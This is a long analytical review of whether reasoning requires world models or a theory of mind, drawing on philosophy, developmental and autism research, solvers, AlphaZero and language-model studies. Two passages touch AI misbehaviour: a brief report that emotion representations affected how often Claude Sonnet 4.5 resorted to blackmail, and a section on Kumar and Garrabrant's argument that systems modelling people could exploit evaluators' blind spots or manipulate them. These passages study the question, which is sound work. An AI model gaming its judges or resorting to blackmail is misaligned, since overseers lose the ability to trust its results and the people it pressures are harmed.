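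Barenholtz's comparison shows that successful decoding, even with new examples, is weak evidence of a world model unless it clearly exceeds what word associations can provide. He does not conclude that language models have no world models. The vectors for Wikipedia articles had an advantage, because somebody had already identified the right place or person, whereas a language model has to do this from the name. The comparison also does not cover experiments in which researchers change a model's internal activity and observe its behaviour.

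### Partial models and larger systems

Defenders of world models can accept most of these failures. They can argue that a map that leaves out the suburbs is still a map, and that a representation of an Othello board is still a world model even if local rules produce it. The networks studied are also small. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and the chess models 86 million, while commercial models have billions. Training rewarded these networks only for the next move or turn, so it did little to encourage learning anything that this task did not require. The study of the taxi model's internal map also suggests that critics can mistake a failure to use a world model for the absence of one.

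Critics can reply that these tests were unusually favourable. The worlds were tiny, the rules were exact, and the models saw millions of examples that obeyed them. Ordinary text describes a much larger world and contains mistakes and lies. If a network can train on ten million legal chess games and still not follow the rules reliably, fluent text about the world is poor evidence that a larger model represents the world coherently. The program that drops discs at random shows that nearly perfect prediction is sometimes possible without a world model.

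Part of the disagreement is about what a world model should explain. A partial model is enough to explain why Othello-GPT predicts legal moves in games it has never seen. Predicting whether a system will cope with a closed road or an unusual opening in a game requires knowing how complete its model is and how reliably it tracks the current state.

These results do not settle whether reasoning requires a world model. Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but it predicts each move in a single pass and was never trained to plan. This suggests that a system can have a world model while doing little or no reasoning. Reasoning may still require a world model. A counterexample would be a system that reasons well about a domain without a model of it, and a failed probe would not be enough to show that the model is absent.

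There is some evidence that large commercial models use particular facts about the world. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In a 2026 study that Barenholtz discusses, Sofroniew and colleagues could tell from the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 which emotion a character in a story was feeling. They also found that these representations of emotion influenced the model's behaviour, including how often it resorted to blackmail.

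Barenholtz could not test the original stories, but he used similar ones that avoided naming the emotion. Static word vectors identified the right emotion out of 12 in 41 to 51 per cent of these stories, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. The effects on behaviour are therefore better evidence than the decoding. But neither these effects nor the change from Texas to California shows that a model's knowledge forms a coherent whole. Vafa and colleagues' tests compare a model with the complete rules of its world, and nobody has such rules for the world that ordinary text describes. Researchers could still test a large model on a small invented world described only in the prompt. They could edit the model's internal record of one fact and see whether its answers to all the questions that depend on that fact change together.

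## Arguments that reasoning requires a theory of mind

Some philosophers and psychologists think that reasoning requires a theory of mind, even reasoning about things that can be modeled without representing minds, such as a chessboard or a street map.

### Belief and the possibility of error

The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Rational animals* (1982), gave the most ambitious argument for this view. He had sketched it earlier in *Thought and Talk* (1975), which has a Portuguese edition, *Pensamento e fala*. Applied to reasoning, it has four premises:

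1. Anything that reasons has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief can interpret what others say.
4. Interpreting what others say involves attributing beliefs to them.

If all four are true, anything that reasons has a theory of mind. Davidson links reasoning to belief almost by definition. For him, a rational animal is one that has beliefs, desires and similar attitudes, however confused.

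Davidson argues that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. He imagines believing there is a coin in his pocket and then finding none. To be surprised, he has to notice that his earlier belief differs from his current one, and so to think that the earlier one was false, which is a belief about a belief. He claims only that nothing could have a normal stock of beliefs without being open to this kind of surprise, not that people think about their beliefs all the time.

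Davidson thinks that people get the concept of belief only by using it to interpret other people's speech. If a woman says "It is raining" on a dry day and means what everyone else means by those words, she must be wrong about the weather. A listener needs the concept of belief to allow for the difference between what the woman thinks is true and what is true.

He admitted that he could not prove this last step and offered an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground can see which direction an object is in but not how far away it is, while someone who can move can work out the distance by looking from two places. Davidson suggests that the idea of how things really are also requires two viewpoints, those of two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other about it. Murphy's course notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with two monkeys that respond to each other's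 alarm calls. If one mistakes a lion for a gazelle in poor light, the other can notice that the first monkey's response is wrong. A lone monkey could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could not think of its response as a mistake.

Animals seem to be counterexamples. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak, doesn't see it swerve up a maple, and barks up the oak. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but it is hard to see what would distinguish these two beliefs in a dog. He grants that attributing beliefs to a dog is often the best way to predict what it will do. But someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict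 one equally well by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, and that explanation would be false. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, replies that the oak example shows only that human concepts are too fine-grained to describe a dog's beliefs exactly, not that the dog has none.

The philosopher Adina Roskies raises a different difficulty, which is that "the concept of belief" can mean more than one thing. On a demanding reading, a child has the concept only if she can pass the false-belief task. The argument would then imply that two-year-olds, who usually fail it, have no beliefs, although many of them can say that they think the ball is under the bed. Some researchers hold that infants of 15 months understand false beliefs, because they look longer when a person searches for a toy in its new place without having seen anyone move it. Other laboratories have had mixed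 success in repeating such results. But if infants do understand false beliefs, the concept does not depend on being able to interpret speech. So on the demanding reading, the argument fails whether or not infants understand false beliefs.

On a weaker reading, having the concept of belief requires only grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. This reading fits Davidson's remarks about surprise better, but babies seem to meet the condition too. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, then added a second toy behind it. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes the longer looking as a sign of surprise in infants more than a year away from talking.

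A defender of Davidson can reply that the infants noticed a mismatch without thinking of their own expectation as false. A supermarket checkout that beeps when a bag weighs too much also registers a mismatch, and nobody thinks it has a concept of belief. But this reply makes the concept more demanding again, which brings back the problem of the two-year-olds. Davidson needs a reading of "concept of belief" on which every believer has the concept but no creature without language does, and he does not supply one.

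Ludwig attacks the step that Davidson left unproved. A walker sees what he takes to be a man on a hillside. Two minutes later and closer up, he sees a small withered tree in the same place. Men don't turn into trees and trees don't spring up in two minutes, so he has to give up one of his beliefs. If he has the concept of belief, he can conclude on his own that he was wrong before, by comparing his viewpoints at two different times. Davidson's own analogy supports Ludwig, because someone who is free to walk can measure a distance without a companion. Davidson could insist that only a standard shared with others separates being wrong from changing one's mind, but he would be assuming what he had to show.

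If the argument worked, it would establish the constitutive claim, and it would apply to a mathematician proving a theorem alone, since she has beliefs about numbers. She would not have to think about other people while she worked. Ludwig argues that having a concept means being able to use it, so she would only need to be able to interpret others if she met them. A program that searches for proofs is a harder case. It is far from obvious that it has beliefs, so Davidson could deny that it reasons.

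Some readers think Davidson meant only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language has beliefs. On that reading, his argument is about evidence for beliefs and does not show that reasoning requires a theory of mind.

### Reasons as moves between people

The philosopher Robert Brandom starts from what people do with reasons. They offer them, ask for them and object to them. An argument based on his view has three premises:

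1. To reason is to take part in giving and asking for reasons.
2. Taking part requires keeping track of what others are committed to.
3. Keeping track of what others are committed to requires a theory of mind.

In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom compares conversation to keeping score in a game. A remark matters because it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute to one another and acknowledge as their own. For example, if Ann says her train leaves at five, she is committed to its leaving before six, and others may ask how she knows. If Ben points out that she has last year's timetable, she loses her entitlement to the claim but remains committed to it until she takes it back.

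Ann and Ben can also keep different scores. Suppose Ben knows that the five o'clock train doesn't stop at Leeds, but Ann doesn't. If Ann says she will take it, Ben can work out that she has committed herself to a train that won't stop at Leeds. To follow the conversation, he has to distinguish what follows from her remark given the facts from what she would accept. A child does something similar in the Sally-Anne story.

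Scorekeeping matters to reasoning because Brandom's *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* identifies the content of a concept with its role in reasoning. It describes being rational as being able to tell in practice what is a reason for what. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things does not have the concept of red, because it can't tell that a thing's being red is a reason to deny that it is green.

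One objection is that people also reason alone. Graves explains that, according to Brandom, anyone who makes a judgement has to fit it together with her earlier judgements and reject those that are incompatible with it. A mathematician can do this alone, but then her own commitments seem to give her all the material she needs, and it is unclear why she must keep track of anyone else's. The proof checker Lean also distinguishes good steps from bad ones without tracking anyone's commitments.

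Brandom can reply that a rule binds someone only if there is a difference between following it and merely seeming to, and that other people's assessments make this difference. He cannot easily give up this social element. According to the philosopher John MacFarlane, if Brandom's theory explains meaning by what people do, the relevant activity is keeping score rather than drawing inferences. Lean's rules, too, count as a standard of proof only because mathematicians treat them as one. This reply explains where standards of reasoning come from, but it does not show that everyone who applies them must also keep score on others.

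Keeping score may not even require a theory of mind, because a commitment is not a mental state. A liar is committed to what she says but does not believe it, and people are committed to consequences of their claims even when those consequences have never occurred to them. A clerk could record who has asserted what without knowing what they think. But in practice, scorekeepers often have to judge intentions, for instance to decide whether a remark was a promise or a joke. So although the argument is meant to support the constitutive claim, it shows at most that reasoning requires an ability that people usually exercise with the help of a theory of mind.

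The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber propose in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved so that people could devise arguments to persuade others and evaluate the arguments they hear. This suggests another link between reasoning and a theory of mind, because people persuade a listener better when they work out what she already accepts and what she will doubt.

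Mercier and Sperber's evidence is the pattern of mistakes people make when they reason. People tend to look for arguments that support what they already think, which is a serious fault if reasoning is for finding the truth but quite useful if it is for winning arguments. Mercier and Sperber add that this bias also appears when people reason in advance about opinions they may have to defend, and that it favours decisions that are easy to justify over better ones. In groups, however, better arguments win out over time, according to The Wilson Quarterly's (2011) summary of their view.

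Groups solve a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason more often than individuals do. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose E and 4. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), 9 per cent of students who worked alone found the answer, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six.

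The discussion itself seems to have helped, because the groups succeeded more often than they would have if one member had simply known the answer and told the rest. If each person has a 9 per cent chance of solving the puzzle, a group of six contains at least one solver only 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.91⁶). The study was small, however, with 32 people working alone and 20 groups.

The argument is weak where it infers what reasoning requires now from why it evolved. Feathers probably evolved before flight, perhaps for warmth or display, but flying does not depend on those earlier uses. Reasoning could similarly have begun as a way to persuade others and later become useful for private planning. Mercier and Sperber can answer that people's bias towards their own side shows how much solitary reasoning still resembles arguing. But a person can have this bias without thinking about a listener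 at every step. Judging an argument also doesn't always require a view about anyone's beliefs, since a reader can check whether the premises support the conclusion without knowing who wrote them.

Andrew Wiles did most of the reasoning for his proof of Fermat's last theorem before he had a critic, but he still needed one, as Mercier and Sperber would expect. He worked on the proof largely in secret for about seven years. After he announced it in 1993, a colleague who was checking the manuscript found a gap, and Wiles needed about another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it.

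An evolutionary argument of this kind doesn't support the constitutive claim. It doesn't support the developmental claim either, because that is about how an individual, rather than a species, comes to reason. It is more relevant to the practical claim, because people write most arguments for readers who may disagree.

### Checking one's own conclusions

Even solitary reasoning involves one mind, the reasoner's own, and attributing beliefs to oneself is part of a theory of mind. This suggests an argument that does not depend on an audience:

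1. Reasoning well requires checking one's own conclusions.
2. Checking a conclusion requires representing it as a belief of one's own that may be false.
3. People represent their own beliefs with the same faculty that they use to represent other people's.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended the last of these premises in *How We Know Our Own Minds* (2009). He thinks people cannot observe their own judgements and decisions directly and have to infer them from their behaviour, circumstances and the words that run through their heads, much as they infer what other people think.

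He draws on studies of patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one case, researchers showed the instruction "Walk" only to the half that could not speak. The patient got up, and when they asked him why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The speaking half had not seen the instruction, so it had apparently made up a plausible reason, which the patient took for his real one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it had added two numbers was inaccurate in a similar way.

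Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2003) dispute this account and propose a separate mechanism for self-knowledge. It takes a belief such as "it is raining" and simply produces the belief "I believe that it is raining". If they are right, a person could know her own beliefs well and still be very bad at working out anyone else's.

The claim that checking a conclusion requires representing it as a belief is more doubtful. Someone who solves 3x + 5 = 20 and gets x = 5 can put 5 back into the equation and find that 15 + 5 is 20. If she had got 6, she would find 23 and know that something was wrong. She compares numbers without thinking about her own beliefs. Ludwig makes the same point about the walker on the hillside, who has to give up one of his beliefs to stay consistent but does not need the concept of belief to do so.

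Even caution about a doubtful answer may not require thoughts about beliefs. David Smith and colleagues (1995) trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a particular high tone and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial and move on to an easy one. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones that were hard to tell from the high one. It might have known that it was unsure, but Carruthers himself argued in 2008 that such results have a simpler explanation. If an animal leans almost equally towards two answers, neither is very attractive, and it can choose a safe third option without representing its own uncertainty. If this is right, a good deal of useful checking can work in the same way.

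The best reply is about mistakes that are not visible in the written work. Someone who knows that she drops minus signs when she is tired will recheck last night's algebra even if it looks fine. A person who realises that she believes a theorem only because a friend mentioned it will rely on it less than on one she has proved. Both people judge a conclusion by how they came to hold it. The student who trusted Dijkstra's algorithm with discounted train fares had a similar problem, because she had made an assumption without noticing it. She might find the error by asking herself what she had been taking for granted.

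She could also find it by testing each step of the argument against the example that went wrong, looking for a bad step rather than a false belief. Similarly, a programmer can notice that a calculator gives wrong answers for very large numbers and distrust those answers without thinking that the calculator believes anything. Theory of mind may therefore be a convenient way to find hidden assumptions, but it is probably not the only way.

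This argument applies more directly to solitary theorem proving than the social arguments do, but it supports only a limited form of the practical claim. If Carruthers is right about self-knowledge, people use their theory of mind for some of the more reflective kinds of checking. A different kind of reasoner might check its work with a separate mechanism, or with methods that never represent beliefs.

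### Acting among other people

The remaining argument extends the case for world models to environments with people in them:

1. Acting competently over many steps requires a world model of the environment.
2. Some environments contain people.
3. A world model of people must represent their beliefs, desires and intentions.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues offers some support for the need for a world model. Many environments contain people, and the remaining question is whether a model has to represent their minds. This question has a long history in research on animals.

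Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. One piece of food was in the open, and another was behind a barrier where only the low-ranking chimpanzee could see it. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece, as if it knew what its rival could see.

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli objected that a rule about behaviour explains this equally well. For instance, the chimpanzee might have learned to avoid food that a dominant animal has been facing. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk (2003) added that even a chimpanzee that attributes seeing must infer it from something observable, such as the direction of a face, and then use it to predict behaviour. If the chimpanzee can predict the behaviour directly from the direction of the face, also thinking about seeing doesn't change the prediction.

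As long as beliefs depend only on observable events, some set of rules about behaviour will predict actions as well as attributed beliefs do. Let h be everything observable that has happened to Sally, and suppose that her belief about the sandwich is b = g(h). If an observer predicts her action from her belief, a = f(b), then the rule a = f(g(h)) gives the same prediction from h alone. In the original story, the rule could be that people look for a thing where it was when they last saw it, with "saw" replaced by "faced it with their eyes open and nothing in the way".

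But the number of such rules grows quickly. Suppose there are five ways for Sally to find out about the move, such as seeing it, hearing about it or reading a note, and six things she may then do differently, such as looking under the couch or accusing Anne. Linking each way of finding out directly to each action takes 5 × 6 = 30 rules. If an observer instead works out whether Sally knows, and predicts her actions from that, 5 + 6 = 11 rules are enough. The psychologist Andrew Whiten defended this kind of explanation in research on primates, and called the state in the middle, here Sally's knowledge, an intervening variable.

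Representing Sally's knowledge as an intermediate state also helps with new cases. An observer who does this and learns that a doorbell camera has shown Sally the move can immediately predict all six actions, while an observer with a separate rule for each action has to learn six new rules. An agent with limited memory and experience therefore has a good reason to represent something like Sally's knowledge, although it doesn't have to.

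Whether this state counts as a "belief" is partly a matter of definition. The state does most of what an attributed belief has to do. It depends on what Sally has witnessed, stays the same when the sandwich moves without her noticing, and, together with what she wants, predicts what she will do. Povinelli could still object that an animal may use such a state without thinking of it as mental.

He and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes therefore proposed tests in which animals have to draw on their own experience of seeing or not seeing. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind with great apes. Some apes first learned that a new barrier was opaque, while others learned that a barrier that looked the same from a distance was see-through. The apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Those that had learned that the barrier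 was opaque tended to look towards the place where the man had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there. They had never watched anyone else behind this barrier, so they could not have learned a rule from how others behave there. A critic can still suggest that they generalised from their own behaviour, since they too had been unable to see what happened on the other side.

The argument from environments with people supports the practical claim, but only for systems that have to deal with people. It does not apply to someone proving a theorem alone, because the steps of a proof don't depend on what anybody wants or believes. A language model is an unusual case because nearly everything it learns to predict is text that people wrote. Even in a page of algebra, the writer explains some steps and skips others based on what they think readers know. A model might predict these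 choices by representing what writers and readers know, or by using a very large stock of rules about text.

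## Cases where reasoning and theory of mind come apart

If reasoning requires a theory of mind, nobody should be able to reason well without one. The philosophical arguments for this view all have disputed premises. Psychologists can test it more directly by looking for a dissociation, a case in which one ability is intact while the other is absent or impaired.

### What a dissociation proves

Suppose a man who has had a stroke passes a reasoning test but fails a theory-of-mind test. This doesn't by itself show that he can reason without a theory of mind, because the theory-of-mind test may just have been harder. Suppose both tests use working memory, and the reasoning test needs 40 units of it while the theory-of-mind test needs 60. If the stroke left him with 50 units, he will pass the first test and fail the second, even if his theory of mind is undamaged.

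This explanation would fail if another patient passed the theory-of-mind test and failed the reasoning test, because anyone with enough working memory for the harder test has enough for the easier one. Psychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. It is good evidence that two abilities depend on partly different processes, but those processes may still belong to one system. For example, David Plaut (1995) damaged a simulated network that had learned to read words. Damage in one place mainly affected its reading of abstract words and damage in another mainly affected its reading of concrete ones, although the same network read both.

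### Beliefs and photographs

A child can fail the false-belief task because she can't resist pointing to where the object really is. Saxe (2008), in *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, explains that researchers can check for this with an equally difficult task that doesn't involve anyone's thoughts.

The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik (1990) devised a test in which a photograph takes the place of Sally's belief. In one of her puppet shows, Bert puts Rubber Duckie on a bed and takes a Polaroid photograph. Ernie then moves the duck to the bathtub. The child, who has not seen the photograph, has to say where Rubber Duckie is in the picture. Like Sally's belief, the photograph records an earlier situation and doesn't change when the object moves.

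Four-year-olds in Zaitchik's first experiment got 89 per cent of the belief questions right but only 67 per cent of the photograph questions, even though a child can hold a photograph and look at it. In a second experiment, with 26 children, the figures were 94 and 72 per cent.

In *“Theory of Mind” as a Mechanism of Selective Attention* (2000), Leslie reports that only 20 per cent of autistic children passed the 1985 Sally and Anne test, compared with 85 per cent of ordinary four-year-olds and 86 per cent of children with Down syndrome. The autistic children were about 12 years old and had a higher average IQ than the children with Down syndrome (82 against 64). In *Domain specificity in conceptual development* (1992), Leslie and Laila Thaiss gave autistic children two false-belief tasks and two photograph tasks. The children did badly on the belief tasks, as usual, but answered the photograph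 questions almost perfectly. They also did better than on the belief tasks when they used a map with a sticker marking where a doll had been before it moved.

Leslie calls this a double dissociation because ordinary four-year-olds did slightly better on belief tasks than on photograph tasks in all five experiments that compared the two. This half of the evidence is much weaker, since most ordinary four-year-olds in the 1992 study passed both kinds of task and the difference in their scores was not statistically significant.

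The photograph task takes only a step or two of reasoning. *Logical, analogical, and psychological reasoning in autism* describes a broader test, in which autistic children did about as well as other children on analogies and on transitive inferences, such as working out who is tallest from two comparisons.

### Doubts about the evidence from autism

The photograph of the duck on the bed is out of date but not false, because it correctly shows where the duck was. Sally's belief is about where her sandwich is now, and it is wrong. Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, argues that a misleading signpost is a better comparison for a false belief. For example, a sign points to an ice-cream van at the playground, the van moves to the church, and the child has to say where the sign shows the van to be. Autistic children did as badly on such tests as on false-belief tasks, even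 in a version that needed little language, but they did well on separate tests of self-control and working memory.

Leekam concludes that autistic children have difficulty with anything that misrepresents the present, whether a belief or a sign. If she is right, their difficulty is partly in reasoning about representations, and the photograph results make reasoning and theory of mind look more separate than they are.

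A more basic objection is that many autistic people have a theory of mind. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, review evidence that many autistic children and adults pass the standard tests, and that children with language impairments, deaf children and others often fail them. Vocabulary predicts false-belief scores better than a diagnosis of autism does. Some well-known findings also failed to replicate. In an early study, autistic children scored 1.71 standard deviations lower than others at putting pictures in order when the story depended on a character's intentions. Four later attempts to repeat the study found a combined difference of 0.04.

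Gernsbacher and Yergeau also question whether the tests measure a single ability. If two tests measure the same thing, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. But across 27 samples, scores on a test about characters in short stories and a test of reading expressions from photographs of eyes had an average correlation of only 0.09.

These criticisms imply that a diagnosis of autism does not show that a person lacks a theory of mind, so autistic people who reason well are not automatically counterexamples to the claim that reasoning requires one. The criticisms do not support the claim itself.

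Language demands do not easily explain the contrast between performance on photograph tasks and false-belief tasks, because in both the tester tells a story and asks a question about it. But the contrast is not unique to autism. According to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign also reliably pass photograph tasks but struggle with false-belief tasks. These children may have had fewer conversations about what people think, so the contrast in their performance could reflect a delay in learning.

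A blog post, *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, answers the objection about language with a study by Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2009). They recorded where people looked while watching a film, so nobody had to answer a question. Other adults looked ahead to the place where a character with a false belief would search, but autistic adults who could pass the spoken tests did not. Leekam replies that a viewer can look to the right place by following the direction of the character's head, without thinking about beliefs.

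A patient known as S.A. shows more clearly that an adult's theory of mind does not depend on grammar. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) found that S.A., who had lost most of his grammar through brain damage, could still work out the causes of events and what someone would wrongly think was in a container. Both abilities survived the loss of grammar, so his case doesn't show that either can exist without the other. It also doesn't show that anyone could acquire a theory of mind without language, because he had learned to speak normally as a child.

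### Adults who reason differently

Isabelle Soulières and colleagues (2009) gave 15 autistic and 18 non-autistic people Raven's matrices, a test where people find the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. The autistic group was faster and about as accurate as the non-autistic group.

Autistic adults differed more from other adults in a study by Judith Pijnacker and colleagues (2009), which compared 28 of each. Suppose someone hears that Mia gets to work by nine if she catches the early train, and that she has caught it. The obvious conclusion is that she gets there by nine, but many people become less sure if they also hear that a signal failure can delay the train. The autistic adults were more likely to stick with the first conclusion.

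Pijnacker and colleagues attribute this to a difficulty with exceptions. Another possibility is that listeners wonder why the speaker mentioned signal failures and infer that there may have been one. If so, a theory of mind affects which premises people think they have been given, rather than how they reason from those premises.

Tests of both abilities in the same person provide more direct evidence. Cordelia Fine and colleagues (2001) studied B.M., a man with early damage to the left amygdala. He had severe difficulty representing mental states but passed 16 tests of executive function, the abilities people use to plan, keep information in mind and suppress impulses. Chris Bird and colleagues (2004) found the opposite pattern in G.T., a woman with extensive damage to the middle of her frontal lobes. She had trouble with planning and memory but no significant impairment on theory-of-mind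 tasks.

Together, the two patients show a double dissociation between theory of mind and executive function. This does not necessarily extend to reasoning, which relies on executive function but is not the same thing. The two cases also come from different studies, which used different tests.

In young children, theory of mind and executive function tend to develop together. Rory Devine and Claire Hughes (2014) combined 102 studies of almost 10,000 children aged three to six and found a correlation of 0.38 between false-belief performance and executive function, so about 14 per cent (0.38²) of the variation in one is associated with variation in the other. Elizabeth Pellicano also found a correlation in 30 autistic children, averaging five and a half years old, even after allowing for age and ability. Some of these children had a poor theory of mind and intact executive function, but none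 showed the reverse.

Part of the correlation probably comes from the false-belief task itself. Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) argue that people assume by default that others' beliefs are true, so a child has to suppress this assumption to answer correctly about Sally. A child with weak self-control would then fail even if she understood beliefs.

In the studies that followed children over time, early executive function predicted later false-belief performance, but early false-belief performance did not predict later executive function. If children needed a theory of mind to become good reasoners, we would expect the opposite pattern, at least for the parts of reasoning that depend on planning and self-control. But correlations over time can't establish causation, and three-year-olds who fail the false-belief task already understand a good deal about what people want and see.

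### Solvers, AlphaZero and AlphaProof

It is hard to be sure that a person has no theory of mind at all, but much easier with some computer programs, because their designers know what they put in.

A logic solver checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. Suppose Ann or Ben is coming to dinner, and Carl comes if either of them does. A solver can assume that Carl stays at home. Then neither Ann nor Ben is coming, which contradicts the first statement, so Carl must be coming. The solver would take the same steps if the names stood for valves in a boiler.

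Solvers have settled questions that nobody had been able to answer. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek (2016) asked whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. Their solver showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. It had no training data, so it did not recall the answer. It reached its conclusion through steps that each support the next, and it searched in the sense that Nwadike and colleagues require.

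AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, shows that a system can also learn to reason in this way. It started with only the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi and improved by playing against itself. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search uses these estimates to choose which continuations to explore. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

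AlphaZero can anticipate an opponent's moves without a theory of mind. Its search uses the same network for both players and reverses the score, since a good position for one is bad for the other. This builds in the assumption that the opponent is trying to win, so AlphaZero doesn't infer that aim from behaviour. Both players see the whole board, so it doesn't need to track what the opponent doesn't know.

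Poker is different because players hide their cards. Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, works out how it would play every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't reveal the one it has. This calculation takes into account what opponents can learn, but it is still far from attributing beliefs to a particular person.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. But it is a less clear case than AlphaZero because it learned much more from human work. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper in *Nature*, its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs. It then practiced on some 80 million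 formal statements, which a language model had produced from about a million problems written in ordinary language.

AlphaProof had to find its own proofs of those statements, and Lean checked them, so it does more than recall human proofs. But it may also have picked up some representation of what readers know from the text it was trained on. A cleaner test would use a system that starts from axioms alone. Gabriel Poesia and colleagues (2024) built a small one that invents its own conjectures in logic, arithmetic and group theory and learns to prove them, though its results are far simpler than olympiad problems.

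Davidson could deny that any of these programs reason, because they have no beliefs. Even so, a system can work through a long argument correctly without representing anyone's mind, and that is what matters for knowing what such a system needs. If reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that support one another, solvers are counterexamples to the claim that having a theory of mind is part of what reasoning is.

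A better objection is that these domains are closed. People chose the question about coloured numbers, decided how to express it and supplied the rules. A system that has to decide which question is worth asking, or what a vague request means, may well need to know about people. Solvers and AlphaZero show that not all reasoning requires a theory of mind, but they do not test whether general reasoning in a world full of people requires one.

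AlphaZero also refutes the general form of the developmental claim, but not the claim as it applies to children. Even the autistic children who failed the false-belief task grew up among people who talked to them, and Leslie reports that they were perfect at judging what someone else could see. None of the human studies includes a person who learned to reason without any understanding of others.

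### AI that does not model people

In 2019 the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that researchers should put more work into advanced AI systems that reason without modeling people, partly because people could then check the results more reliably.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that designs public transport for a new city. If the system knows about transport but not about the people who will judge its plan, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. If it also knows what they tend to approve of, it may produce a plan that looks good because it exploits their blind spots. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that high marks are weaker evidence of what the student knows.

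Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's plans are bad, and that the judges approve every good plan and one in ten of the bad ones. Then 91 per cent of approved plans are good (0.5/0.55). If the system learns what the judges overlook and gets eight in ten of its bad plans approved, only 56 per cent of approved plans are good (0.5/0.9), although the judges are as careful as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about manipulation, which is much easier for a system that models human psychology well. They did not think their arguments were decisive, and they admitted that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designers.

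Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system without knowledge of people would not be very useful. An AI system could do a vast number of things, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities, so 20 bits can pick out one option from about a million. A transport planner needs many such bits, for instance about how far passengers will walk and whether they prefer a faster journey or fewer changes. A system that has learned all this has a model of people, even if nobody intended it to.

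This objection is strong for transport but weak for mathematics, because a formal statement in Lean already specifies what counts as success. Someone still has to turn the proofs into something people need, though, and Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that they did not know how to do this.

Oversight causes another difficulty, which Shah and Garrabrant discussed in 2021. Garrabrant pointed out that judging how a system reached its results, and not just the results, gives it much more information about its judges, and Shah agreed. Shah guessed that this might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, a figure he said he had made up, but would make almost no difference to a marketing system, which has to learn about people anyway. Keeping a system ignorant of people could therefore mean giving up close supervision of how it thinks, which Shah considered too valuable to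 lose.

Garrabrant answered that ignorance allows a different kind of supervision. If a system is only supposed to think about physics, any sign that it is thinking about people is a warning. If a system models people all the time, overseers would have to tell harmless uses of that knowledge from manipulative ones, which he thought much harder. Shah accepted that this might work for systems somewhat more capable than humans. He was more worried about far more capable ones, which might learn about people on their own if they had goals that people could help or obstruct.

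Both accepted that a system could do some scientific work with little or no modelling of people. Shah's example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They disagreed about how far this approach could go, and Shah doubted that a system could learn good scientific reasoning in general without learning it from humans. That view is close to the practical claim about systems that learn from human text. AlphaZero and AlphaFold are not evidence against that claim, because neither learned from such text.

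## Whether language models pass theory-of-mind tests by recall

Unlike AlphaZero, which learned only from board games, a language model learns from text full of people describing what other people think, so nobody can be confident that it has no theory of mind. The same text contains the standard tests of theory of mind and their answers, so a model might pass them from memory.

### The early dispute

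In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models two kinds of false-belief task. One is modelled on the Sally-Anne story. In the other, a character finds a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* reports that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either a theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the classic tasks do not really measure one in people.

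The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied the same year by slightly altering the stories. When he made the popcorn bag transparent, models that had solved the original still predicted that the character would believe the label. In other versions, the character could not read, or a friend had already told her what was inside.

In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. People also did worse on altered stories like Ullman's than on the originals, though not as badly as the models, so some of the models' drop may have come from the altered stories being harder.

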